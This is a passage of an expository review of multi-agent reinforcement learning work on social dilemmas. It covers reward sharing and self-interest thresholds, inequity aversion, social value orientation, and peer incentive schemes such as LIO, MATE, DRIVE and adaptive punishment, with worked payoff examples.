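A payoff table isn't enough to work out the threshold when agents have to learn how to cooperate over thousands of steps. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by training agents. The paper reports the largest share of its reward that an agent can keep, called the self-interest level. The figures here are for the share it gives away.

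Their method has three steps.

1. A single agent learns the task, and then more agents gradually join. All of them learn from individual rewards, which usually leads to selfish behaviour.
2. With every agent present, training introduces sharing and increases it in stages up to full sharing.
3. The threshold is the smallest share at which the group's total reward is not significantly worse than the best total found at any share.

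Starting from selfish agents makes the test demanding. If even these agents change their behaviour, the selfish outcome has probably stopped being an equilibrium.

Willis and colleagues used three games, with a separate PPO learner for each agent and five runs. In Commons Harvest, seven agents earn 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster where more remain, and a patch that agents strip bare never recovers. In Clean Up, seven agents also pick apples, but the apples grow only if an agent cleans a polluted river, and cleaning earns nothing.

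With individual rewards, groups of two to four agents managed the apples in Commons Harvest well, but groups of five or more destroyed them. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit but suffers only part of the later shortage, and this part shrinks as the group grows.

| Share given away | Commons Harvest, total reward | Clean Up, total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 295 | 3,646 |
| 71% | 540 | 4,173 |
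| 75% | 510 | 4,613 |
| 78% | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues place the threshold between 67% and 71% in Commons Harvest and between 71% and 75% in Clean Up. Full sharing among seven agents would be 86%. At the top of these ranges, an agent still weights its own reward 2.5 times as heavily as each other agent's in Commons Harvest, and twice as heavily in Clean Up.

The difference between the two games may not be real. In Clean Up, the total at 71% was worse than the best total (p = 0.06), and Willis and colleagues used a significance cutoff of 0.1. With the more common cutoff of 0.05, both games would have the same threshold.

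In recordings from Clean Up made before the agents shared rewards, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode, left to pick apples as soon as some appeared, and came back only when apples had stopped growing. After training with sharing, one of the three cleaned full time. It picked no apples, and its only reward was its share of what the others earned.

The threshold also depends on where training starts. In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues began with agents that had learned the task alone. These agents learned to cooperate even with slightly less sharing than the threshold, though more slowly. In the contribution game, by contrast, the threshold is the same from any starting point.

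Even when the seven agents in Commons Harvest fully shared their rewards, together they earned less than one agent had earned alone. They would have earned more if one had used the policy learned by the lone agent and the other six had waited in an empty corner. Each agent would have received more that way, so the remaining problem was a failure to coordinate or learn rather than defection.

In the third game, Externality Mushrooms, five agents choose between red mushrooms, which give the eater 1, and green ones, which give 2 split among everyone. (Blue mushrooms benefit only the other agents, and orange ones destroy red ones.) Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. The game was not a dilemma, because an agent earns more in the long run by eating green, even though a green mushroom immediately brings the eater only 0.4. Eating green leads to more green mushrooms, and the agent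 gets a share of the reward when others eat them.

Agents that trained in the full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of eating green ones comes many steps later. Agents that trained in gradually larger groups learned to eat green mushrooms from individual rewards alone, and sharing rewards then slightly lowered the total reward. Someone who saw only the first group would probably have blamed selfishness and recommended more sharing.

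### Partly selfish mixtures

Willis and colleagues got their best results at the threshold, with agents that still favoured themselves. Full sharing would be the safest choice if agents learned perfectly, because it makes each agent's reward rise and fall with the group's total.

Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, found a larger gap. A "credo" is their term for the weights an agent puts on three rewards: its own, the average of its team and the average of the whole population. The agent learns from

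$$r_i^{\text{credo}} = \psi\, r_i + \phi\,\bar r_{\text{team}} + \omega\,\bar r_{\text{all}},$$

where the three weights add up to 1. Full sharing is $\omega = 1$.

Radke and colleagues tried 21 combinations of weights, running each one eight times, in a version of Clean Up with six agents in three teams of two. Agents with purely individual rewards did worst. The table shows average reward per agent for four of the other combinations.

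| Own | Team | Everyone | Average reward | Compared with full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 230.3 | – |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 305.5 | +33% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 299.4 | +30% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 249.8 | +8% |

The combination in the second row is equivalent to each agent giving away two thirds of its reward. An agent's own reward then counts 2.5 times as much as any other agent's, the same ratio that Willis and colleagues found at the threshold in Commons Harvest.

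With full sharing, four agents usually cleaned the river and two picked apples, collecting more than 700 each. When the agents put a weight of 0.2 on their own rewards, two cleaned and four picked about 600 apples each. These figures come from single runs that Radke and colleagues chose as typical. The second run looks better than average, because four pickers with 600 apples each would give the six agents a mean of 400, well above the average of 305.5.

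Under full sharing, a cleaner that switched to picking would have raised everyone's reward, including its own, so the four cleaners were not defecting. They were not lazy agents either, because they were working hard, though the job needed only two of them. Radke and colleagues suggest that difficulty with credit assignment kept the extra cleaners from switching. With full sharing, a cleaner receives a steady reward from the apples others pick, and an apple it picks itself adds only 1/6 to that reward. With the partly selfish weights, the same apple adds 1/3, which makes the benefit of picking easier to detect.

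In teams of two, a similar division emerged for a different reason. When agents gave their team's reward a weight of 0.8, two of the three teams each settled on one cleaner and one picker. At 0.6, only one team reliably divided the work this way, and the agents in the other teams tried to rely on that team's cleaning.

Radke (2023), in *The Impact of Teams in Multiagent Systems*, adds some support for the credit explanation. In Clean Up, six agents earned more when split into two teams of three or three teams of two than when all six shared their rewards. In a simpler task, agents in large teams learned smaller differences between the values of their actions than agents in pairs did, so they were less able to tell which actions were useful.

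However, partial sharing does not always make learning easier. In the four-agent contribution game, by the standard used earlier for team rewards, an agent needs about 12 rounds to detect the benefit of contributing under full sharing. At $s = 0.6$, it needs about 108, because the remaining self-interest cancels most of the benefit. A larger weight on an agent's own reward helps it learn work that benefits both itself and the group, such as picking apples, but makes it harder to learn work that lowers its own reward, such as cleaning. Clean Up requires both kinds of work, which may be why a small amount of self-interest worked best.

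Radke and colleagues also tested a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which 25 agents in five teams met random partners. Cooperating lowered an agent's own reward by 1 and raised its partner's by 5. Agents that learned only from their team's average reward cooperated with their teammates, as expected, but almost all of them also cooperated with outsiders, whose rewards they did not share.

Radke and colleagues treat this as a sign that global cooperation does not require full common interest. But the agents could see only which team a partner belonged to, so they could not return favours or punish defectors. Cooperating with an outsider lowered the team's average by 0.2 and earned nothing in return. This loss is small compared with the variation caused by teammates' games, so the agents may not have learned that defecting against outsiders gave a higher reward. If so, more training or a better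 learning algorithm could make them less cooperative.

### Separate policies for the two rewards

Designers sometimes add individual rewards to a purely cooperative task as hints, because the team reward arrives too rarely to learn from. Any fixed mixture of the two rewards risks teaching agents to pursue the hints rather than the team reward. *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces IRAT, a method that gives each agent two policies instead of mixing the rewards.

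1. The individual policy acts in the environment and learns from the individual reward.
2. The team policy learns from the same experience, but from the team reward.
3. Early in training, a penalty for differing from the individual policy keeps the team policy close to it, so the team policy picks up basic skills.
4. This penalty fades, and another one draws the individual policy towards the team policy, so that the agents collect experience that matters to the team.
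5. After training, the agents act with the team policy alone.

Some tests used individual rewards that conflicted with the team's goal. In one task, three agents had to reach a landmark at the same moment to earn a team reward of 20. The individual reward encouraged them to approach the landmark but penalised collisions, and the landmark was too small for all three to reach without colliding. Agents trained on the individual reward alone succeeded less often as training went on, because they learned to avoid one another. Agents trained on the team reward alone learned nothing useful, because they almost never earned it. IRAT agents accepted the collisions and did much better than either group.

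In another task, four agents had to find two landmarks, each counting as found only when at least two agents were there together. The individual reward penalised agents for their distance from the nearest unfound landmark. Finding the first landmark therefore brought a sudden penalty for being far from the second, so agents learned to stop just short of the first. Agents trained with most of the other methods found only one landmark per episode, while IRAT agents went on to earn more reward.

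Wang and colleagues also trained agents for five-a-side football. The team reward was 1 for a goal, and the individual rewards covered position, shooting, passing and possession. IRAT reached an average of six goals within 5 million steps, and the other methods took at least 20 million. Agents that learned only from the team reward matched IRAT near the end of the 50 million steps, but two methods that combined the team and individual rewards did not. One of those two had separate critics for the two kinds of reward, much like Sheikh and Bölöni's bodyguards. None of the agents learned to rely on passing, despite the reward for it, because dribbling into the box was enough to beat the opponents.

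IRAT speeds up learning when agents already have a common goal, but it does not create that goal. In a social dilemma, designers would still have to choose the team reward that the second policy learns from, and the agents' owners would still have to accept it.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about how to divide resources between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes people by whether they maximise their own outcome, their lead over others, everyone's combined outcome or only other people's outcomes.

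McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a reward for learning agents. They describe any division of rewards by an angle,

$$\theta_i = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i},$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ the average of the others'. At 0°, the agent gets everything, at 45° it gets as much as the others on average, and at 90° the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from that target:

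$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta_i\big|.$$

Unlike reward sharing, this penalty depends only on the proportions between payoffs, not on their total. If all four agents in the contribution game earn 1, the angle is 45°. If one agent then keeps its unit, it earns 1.5 while the others earn 0.5, and its angle falls to about 18°. An agent with a target of 45° is penalised for this, so the target can discourage defection. But four agents that each earn 0.1 are also at 45°, so the penalty doesn't encourage them to seek higher payoffs.

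McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Clean Up and HarvestPatch in groups of five. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which each patch of apples dies when its last apple is picked. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the group's total reward.

| Average target | Same target, HarvestPatch | Varied targets, HarvestPatch | Same target, Clean Up | Varied targets, Clean Up |
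|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 588 | – | -10 | – |
| 45° | 666 | 764 | 1 | 6 |
| 75° | – | 1,168 | – | 1,939 |
| 90° | 1,553 | – | 564 | – |

Aiming for equal rewards hardly helped. In Clean Up, when every agent aimed for equality, the population earned almost nothing, because equally low rewards also meet that goal. Agents did much better when they aimed to leave most of the reward to others.

The result of 1,939 in Clean Up is far above anything the uniform populations achieved, but it may not be due to variety, whose benefits McKee and colleagues emphasise. The uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, so 75° may simply have been a better target than 90°. At 45°, where both types of population were tested, the differences between them are small compared with the variation between runs.

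In the uniform populations with a target of 90°, total reward was high, but a small proportion of agents collected most of it. McKee and colleagues warn more generally that shared rewards can produce specialists that do the same job whatever group they are in. An agent that only cleans is useful in a group of apple pickers, but a group of five such agents would collect no apples.

### Envy and guilt

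Economists have a related explanation for why people cooperate more than their own payoffs would justify, which is that many people dislike unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this dislike into learning agents with two penalties:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

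The first penalty applies when others earn more than the agent, and the second when the agent earns more than others. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. In tasks with many steps, agents rarely earn rewards at the same time, so the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards count for less. Each agent can see everyone's running total.

The two penalties have opposite effects in the contribution game. A keeper always earns 1 more than a contributor. If each of the others contributes with probability $q$, contributing changes an agent's expected reward by

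$$-0.5 + \beta q - \alpha(1-q).$$

Guilt turns the social dilemma into a coordination problem, because it makes contributing more attractive as more of the other agents contribute. With $\beta = 1$ and no envy, an agent gains by contributing once $q$ exceeds one half. Universal defection remains an equilibrium, since an agent feels no guilt about defecting when nobody else contributes.

Envy makes contributing less attractive, because a contributor falls behind every agent that keeps its unit. Envy can support cooperation only if agents can reduce the payoffs of those who are ahead. In the experiments, agents could fire a beam that subtracted 50 from another agent's reward and 1 from their own.

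Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five in Clean Up and Harvest. Ordinary learners failed in both.

| | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Large improvement, but most agents must have it | Small improvement when all five have it |
| Envy | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent has it |

In Clean Up, an agent with a guilt penalty on its apples soon learns that cleaning reduces the penalty, since cleaning produces apples for others. In groups of five such agents, two ended up cleaning regularly. An envy penalty did not help, probably because fining a free-rider doesn't teach it to clean.

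Cooperating in Harvest means leaving apples unpicked, so an agent only has to learn restraint. An envious agent penalised others while they were picking too many, and they learned to hold back. Guilt was an unreliable signal here because the differences between agents' rewards depended on where apples happened to be growing.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Clean Up or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. In these games, selfish behaviour brings rewards at once and does its damage later, and ordinary learners struggle to connect the two. A penalty that arrives as soon as one agent earns more than the others gives them an early warning.

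Each remedy has a drawback. Every successful fine destroys 51 units of reward, the value of 51 apples, and the envious groups in Harvest lost much of their gains this way. Guilty agents avoid this waste, but selfish agents can exploit them. Suppose one of the four agents in the contribution game has no guilt term in its reward and always keeps its unit. The other three still contribute if $\beta$ is above 0.75, and they earn 0.5 each while the selfish agent earns 1.5.

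### When equal rewards are the wrong target

Both inequity aversion and a target of 45° treat unequal rewards as evidence that an agent has behaved badly. This makes sense only if agents that behave alike can expect to earn the same. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) show in *Fairness over Equality* that penalising inequality can encourage defection when agents' possible rewards differ.

Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one player has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever the players choose. Each cell gives the first player's payoff, then the second's, with years in prison as negative numbers.

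| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | -1, -6 | -3, -5 |
| **First player defects** | 0, -8 | -2, -7 |

If both cooperate, the second player is 5 behind, so its reward with envy is $-6 - 5\alpha$. If it defects, it serves one year less and its partner serves two more, which shrinks the gap to 2 and makes its reward $-5 - 2\alpha$. Defecting therefore raises its reward by 1 without envy and by $1 + 3\alpha$ with it. The more averse the disadvantaged player is to inequality, the more it gains by defecting against a partner that cooperates.

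Reward sharing does not have this problem here, because the five extra years do not change how much a player's choice adds to or takes off either sentence. Cooperating adds one year to the second player's sentence and takes two off its partner's, so the second player does better by cooperating once it gives away more than a third of its reward, with or without the previous conviction.

Demir and colleagues correct the fairness penalties in three ways.

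1. They compare each agent with its own record. An agent's running total counts as 0 at the lowest level it has had so far and as 1 at the highest. In the prison example, if the players have experienced all four outcomes, both score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, so there is no gap left to envy. A player that defects against a cooperator scores 1 and its partner 0, which now counts as being unfairly ahead.
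2. They give each agent its own weight on the penalty, so that designers can hold agents with more influence over the environment to a higher standard.
3. They let each agent rely on local information. An agent reads the scores of those it can see, and these agents pass on their latest estimates for everyone else.

The first correction applies only within the penalty. Agents still learn from their actual rewards as well.

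The experiments used independent learners with deep Q-networks. In one version of the Coin Game, a coin was worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other. Ordinary learners took every coin and ended with an average return of about zero. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, but the agent with the larger rewards had trouble learning to cooperate. With the corrections, both agents learned faster and took only coins of their own colour. The corrections also improved on the original version of social value orientation.

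In one version of Harvest, five high-reward and five low-reward agents could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. Inequity aversion and social value orientation both created the wrong incentives here. Under inequity aversion, the low-reward agents were penalised so heavily for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the apples. Under social value orientation, both types fired equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones, since this narrowed the gap between them. The corrected methods removed the difference in time spent out of the game and kept the apples growing for longer.

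Differences in ability caused similar problems. When half the agents in Harvest had a wider beam, inequity aversion raised rewards overall but increased the gap between the two types. With the corrections, the two types behaved much more alike and fired less. The corrected agents used only local information, whereas the original methods required every agent's reward at every step.

These experiments apply all three corrections together, so they do not show which one mattered most. The first correction measures agents only against what they have experienced so far, so an agent whose running total has never exceeded 2 scores a perfect 1 when it reaches 2, even if better cooperation would have brought it 10. Designers have to set the weights in the second correction by hand, so they must know in advance which agents have the advantage.

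## Payments and punishments between agents

Reward sharing requires every agent's owner to accept the same rule before training starts. If the owners have not agreed on a rule and no designer can impose a team reward, agents can still change one another's rewards through peer incentives, which are payments for cooperating or punishments for defecting.

In the four-agent contribution game, a payment of just over 0.5 is enough to make an agent contribute. Its contribution is worth 0.5 to each of the other three, so none of them gains by making the whole payment alone. If all three pay 0.2, the contributor receives 0.6 and each payer ends up 0.3 better off. But each payer would do even better if the other two paid the whole amount, so agents can free-ride on payments for cooperation just as they can on cooperation.

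### The Escape Room

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced the Escape Room, a game in which one agent gains enough to compensate the others by itself. In the two-player version, each agent can stay where it is, move to a lever or move to a door. An agent that goes to the door while the other pulls the lever receives 10, and the episode ends. An agent loses 1 for pulling the lever or making any other move, but nothing for staying put. In larger versions, two or three agents must pull the lever to open the door.

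The best joint result for two agents is 9, with 10 for the agent that leaves and -1 for the agent at the lever. That agent would have done better by staying put, so it has no reason of its own to pull the lever.

Suppose agent 2 pulls the lever with probability $q$. On a single move, agent 1's expected reward is $10q - (1-q) = 11q - 1$ for going to the door, 0 for staying and -1 for pulling the lever. While both agents act at random, $q$ is 1/3 and the expected reward for going to the door is about 2.7, so both learn to go there. Then nobody pulls the lever, going to the door earns -1, and staying becomes the best choice. In the experiments, independent learners either stayed at the start or rushed to the door, and their combined reward was negative.

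Any payment between 1 and 10 from the agent at the door to the agent at the lever would leave both better off than staying put. Adding "give a reward" to each agent's list of actions would allow such payments, but an ordinary learner looks for an action's consequences within the same episode. A payment changes what the recipient learns, and the effect may appear only many episodes later. Within the episode, the payer sees only its own lost reward.

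### Learning what to pay

Yang and colleagues' method, Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), gives each agent an incentive function as well as a policy. This function is a network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions, and outputs a payment between zero and a fixed maximum for each of the other agents. Training repeats four steps.

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
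2. Each agent updates its policy, using its own reward plus the payments it received.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function in the direction that would have raised its own reward from the environment in the new episode, minus a charge for the payments it made.

To find this direction, an agent has to differentiate through the other agents' learning. Let $\eta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s incentive function, $\hat\theta_j$ agent $j$'s policy parameters after its update, and $J_i$ agent $i$'s return from the environment. Leaving out the charge, the slope is

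$$\nabla_{\eta_i} J_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta_i}\hat\theta_j\big)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat\theta_j} J_i .$$

The first factor measures how changing the payments would have changed what agent $j$ learned. The second measures how changing agent $j$'s policy affects agent $i$'s return.

A simplified Escape Room shows both factors. Agent 1 goes to the door and offers agent 2 a payment $p$ to pull the lever. Agent 2 pulls it with probability $q$ and otherwise stays put. Agent 2 earns $p - 1$ more by pulling than by staying, so a learning step of size $\beta$ changes its probability of pulling to $\hat q = q + \beta(p-1)$. Agent 1's next return is $11\hat q - 1$, which rises by $11\beta$ for each unit added to the payment. Agent 1 therefore raises its offer, and once $p$ exceeds 1, agent 2 pulls the lever increasingly often.

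LOLA also differentiates through a partner's learning, but a LOLA agent can influence its partner only through its actions in the game. LIO gives agents a separate channel for influence and measures the effect after the partner has learned, instead of predicting it beforehand.

Setting the charge for payments is harder. If agent 1 bore the full cost, each unit added to the payment would cost it $q$ on average. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $q = 1/3$, each added unit would gain it 0.11 and cost it 0.33, so it would learn to pay less, even though paying just over 1 to receive 10 is well worth it. This happens because the calculation counts the whole cost of the payment but only the benefit from a single learning step.

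Yang and colleagues found that if the charge for paying others carried too much weight, payments fell to zero before anyone could learn from them. They multiplied the charge by 0.0001 in Clean Up and removed it altogether in the prisoner's dilemma. In the Escape Room, they kept the full charge but gave it a tenth of the learning rate used for the benefit. The results therefore show what agents learn when training largely shields them from the cost of paying, which is weaker than showing that self-interested agents will choose to pay.

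### What LIO agents achieved

Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible total reward in the Escape Room, which is 9 with two players and 8 with three. They also solved a version with five players. Agents that treated payments as ordinary actions succeeded in some runs and failed in others, as did LOLA agents given the same payment actions. In a variant where only one agent could leave and only the other could pull the lever, a LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner found the cooperative solution in 2 of 20 runs.

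In Clean Up, one of two LIO agents cleaned the river, while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of agents trained centrally on the joint reward, and exceeded that of ordinary learners and agents with a guilt penalty. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

The payments became less precise once the agents were cooperating. Early in training, the apple picker paid more for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it paid for misses too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the picker had forgotten the difference because its partner rarely missed by then.

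### Paying to exploit a partner

An agent that learns to influence others for its own benefit has no incentive to benefit them. Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation gives each player -1 and mutual defection gives each -2. The LIO agent learned to defect while rewarding its partner for cooperating. Without counting those rewards, the LIO agent gets 0 and its partner gets -3.

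A payment of just over 1 is enough to keep the partner cooperating. The partner then gets about -2, roughly what it gets under mutual defection. The experiment did not charge the LIO agent for the payment. The combined reward is -3, which is better than the -4 from mutual defection but worse than the almost -2 that two LIO agents reached.

The recipient did worse in the Escape Room variant with fixed roles, where its average reward, including payments, stayed below the zero it could have had by never moving. Early payments taught it to pull the lever, and it then explored too little to discover that later payments no longer made up for the reward it lost by pulling it.

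LIO also needs a lot of information about the other agents. The basic version uses their exact policies and learning steps. A decentralised version estimates their policies from their behaviour, but it solved the Escape Room more slowly and must still observe or estimate what the others see and do and what rewards they receive. Finally, LIO assumes that agents cannot refuse a payment. An agent that could refuse might have avoided being underpaid at the lever.

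### Exchanging tokens of fixed size

A simpler approach fixes the size of the incentive and lets agents decide only when to send it. Phan and colleagues did this with mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), in which neighbouring agents exchange tokens worth $x$ after each step in the environment.

1. An agent compares its latest reward with its critic's prediction, using the same calculation of $\delta$ as in ordinary actor-critic learning. If the result is at least zero, it sends a token to each neighbour as thanks.
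2. Each neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same comparison. If $\delta$ is at least zero with the token included, it replies with $+x$, and otherwise with $-x$.
3. The agent that sent the token adds the lowest reply to its own reward. Every agent that received a token adds $x$, however many it received.

Taking the lowest reply means that one dissatisfied neighbour is enough to punish an agent, even if everyone else is content.

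In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperators thank each other and accept each other's thanks, so each receives $R + 2x$. A defector sends a token that its victim rejects, so the defector gets $T - x$ and the victim gets $S + x$. Mutual defection still gives $P$. Cooperating is better against a cooperator if $x > (T-R)/3$, and against a defector if $x > P - S$. With the payoffs used above, these thresholds are 1/3 and 1. Phan and colleagues set $x$ to 1, which makes an agent indifferent when its partner defects.

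MATE agents cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and did better than LIO agents in the Coin Game. In a version of Harvest with 12 agents, most other methods improved at first and then declined as agents attacked one another to get the apples, while MATE agents kept cooperating. The critic was essential to cooperation. When agents instead compared each reward with their past average, they learned to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, probably because the average leaves out later consequences.

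### When the reward scale changes

A token of fixed size works only for a certain range of rewards. If every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma becomes ten times as large, the game has the same structure, but the token must exceed 10 to change anyone's choice.

Tokens can also be too large. Phan and colleagues warn that an agent could use large tokens to bribe the others. If the payoffs shrink to a tenth of their size, a victim of defection gets 0.2 less than it would under mutual cooperation, and a token of 1 more than makes up for this. The victim may then accept the token and send a reply that rewards the defector.

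An LIO agent can adjust its payments only up to a maximum that designers fix in advance. With a maximum of 3, it cannot pay its partner enough to cooperate once the payoffs more than triple.

Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE (dynamic reward incentives for variable exchange) to avoid fixed sizes. The agents exchange differences between their rewards.

1. An agent whose latest reward was at least as good as its critic predicted sends the amount of that reward to its neighbours.
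2. Each neighbour subtracts this amount from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference.
3. The sender adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has calculated from its own.

Suppose one player defects and receives 0, while the other cooperates and averages -3. The defector reports 0, and its partner replies with $-3 - 0 = -3$. The defector's reward falls to -3, and the cooperator's rises to $-3 + 3 = 0$. The exchange swaps $T$ and $S$, so cooperating is now better whatever the partner does. The swap still works if every payoff is multiplied by ten, because the difference grows by the same factor, and it still works if the same amount is added to every payoff.

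The same exchange also removes the dilemma from the four-agent contribution game, provided that only the keepers send reports when choices differ and that average rewards match those of the current round.

| Other agents contributing | Reward for contributing | Reward for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | -0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

These adjustments don't sum to zero in groups of more than two. When one of the four agents keeps its unit, it loses 1 and each of the three contributors gains 1, so the total rises from 3 to 5. In training, the extra 2 is only a number, but if the agents' owners settled the adjustments in money, an outsider would have to supply it.

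Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with 12 agents, using 20 runs each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally in the larger games, with DRIVE slightly ahead in the four-agent Coin Game and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest.

The differences appeared when rewards changed during training. In separate tests, rewards grew steadily to five times their original size, shrank to less than 2% of it, jumped at least tenfold, or rose and fell in waves that gradually faded.

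| Method | Effect of changing rewards |
|---|---|
| DRIVE | Little change, apart from brief dips when the waves came close to zero |
| MATE | Cooperation held only in Harvest with steadily growing rewards; elsewhere it fell, sometimes below that of ordinary learners |
| LIO | Held in the four-agent Coin Game, fell elsewhere |

The comparison supports the argument about scale but covers only changes that affect every agent equally. If a worn sensor reports half of one robot's true reward, that robot's neighbours will appear to be exploiting it.

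Unequal opportunities between agents cause a similar problem. In Demir and colleagues' prison example, if both players cooperate and report their rewards, DRIVE takes 10 from the player without the conviction and gives 10 to the other, although neither has defected.

### Breaking the protocol

MATE and DRIVE agents follow built-in rules for when to send incentives and how large to make them. Training therefore cannot gradually remove the incentives, whereas it can in LIO because agents are charged for their payments. But every agent's owner has to install the MATE or DRIVE rules and leave them in place.

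A DRIVE agent can escape punishment by defecting without reporting its reward. Its partner then has nothing to reply to, so the defector keeps the full temptation payoff. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange and gains no stable advantage. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the exchange adds nothing to mutual cooperation, so the agent loses little by not reporting. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that incentives based on agents' self-reports cannot punish an agent that always defects and never reports.

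A neighbour can gain from a false reply too. Replying with -10 instead of 0 lowers the sender's reward by 10 and raises the neighbour's by the same amount. The protocol also requires agents to disclose their rewards, which competing firms may refuse to do. MATE reveals less, because a token shows only that an agent's situation has met its expectations.

Phan and colleagues tested MATE with one agent that ignored all or part of the protocol. In the four-agent Coin Game, the group cooperated less than before but still more than ordinary learners did. In Harvest with 12 agents, the group's performance hardly changed. These tests measured the whole group, so they do not show whether the agent that broke the rules benefited.

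### Shares and reputations

Agents could also choose how much of their rewards to share. *Learning to Participate Through Trading of Reward Shares* (2023) lets agents acquire stakes in one another's rewards, as investors buy shares in companies. The contribution game shows why such a market may be slow to start. Agents keep their units until they have given away half of their rewards, and everyone earns nothing until then. A small trade therefore swaps one share of zero for another, which gives the traders no reason to trade more. Phan and colleagues add that an earlier market-based method needs a central market, and that the number of possible trades grows exponentially with the number of agents.

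Agents can also influence each other's rewards through reputation. In LR2, from *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent learns one policy for cooperating or defecting and another for rating its neighbours. The ratings an agent receives affect its reward, so neighbours can encourage it to cooperate without a fixed definition of good behaviour. But agents learn to give ratings that serve their own objectives, so a rating, like a payment in LIO, could reward a neighbour for being easy to exploit.

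### Who will punish?

Punishment between agents can fall on the defector alone, unlike a group fine. But the punisher has to see which agent kept its unit, and punishing usually also reduces the punisher's own reward.

Suppose one of three contributors spends 0.6 to fine the fourth agent for keeping its unit. If the fourth agent then starts contributing, all three gain 0.5 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is worth 9.5 to each of them, far more than the cost of the fine. But the other two contributors gain just as much without spending the 0.6. Agents can therefore free-ride on punishment as well as on contributions, which economists call a second-order dilemma.

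Even a lone punisher may not learn that punishing benefits it. As with payments, the punisher loses reward at once and benefits only after the target's policy has changed. An ordinary learner therefore tends to stop punishing before the punishment has any effect. The envious agents in Harvest did punish, because fining an agent that was ahead reduced their own envy penalty. Avalon-M1's punishment stage also kept contributions high, but its language models had already learned about punishment from human writing before that training began.

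### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) avoid the second-order dilemma by building punishment into the agents. To identify defection, each agent in their method, APC, trains a network to choose the action that another agent would take if it wanted to lower the first agent's reward. The other agent's actual action counts as a defection if the network gives it an above-average probability, which means above 25% when there are four possible actions.

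The size of the fine depends on this probability. An agent that commits the most harmful action loses the full fine $\delta$, and its punisher pays the full cost $c$. Less harmful actions reduce both amounts in proportion. In a public goods game that allowed partial contributions, an agent that contributed nothing paid the full fine, one that contributed a tenth of its endowment paid 79% of the fine, and one that contributed a fifth paid 70%.

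"Adaptive" refers mainly to how often agents punish. They start by punishing every defection they detect. Training is divided into time windows, and punishment counts as having failed in a window if the target kept defecting about as often as before. If punishment has failed in 4 of 10 earlier windows, the agent punishes only 60% of later defections.

In the standard public goods game, five agents can each contribute 1 to a pool that triples and is then split equally. Contributing costs an agent 0.4 overall. If each of the other four fines it $\delta$ for keeping, contributing changes its reward by

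$$-0.4 + 4\delta,$$

so any fine above 0.1 should be enough. In the experiments, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every cost tested, up to 1.4. A fine of 0.2 worked only when the cost was at most 0.4. In the formula the cost cancels out, because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes itself, but a high cost apparently made learning harder.

Tang and colleagues then tested APC on the Coin Game and three other grid games, with five runs each:

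- In the snowdrift game, four agents each receive 6 when any of them clears a pile of snow, which costs the one that clears it 4.
- In the stag hunt, a stag is worth 10 points to the group but takes at least two of the four agents to catch, while an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point.
- In the foraging game, some of the 12 agents can pick forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries from 3 to 1.

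The table shows the group's total reward from the environment. This total leaves out fines and the reward agents give up to punish others, so it does not show how much of the gain the agents lost to enforcement.

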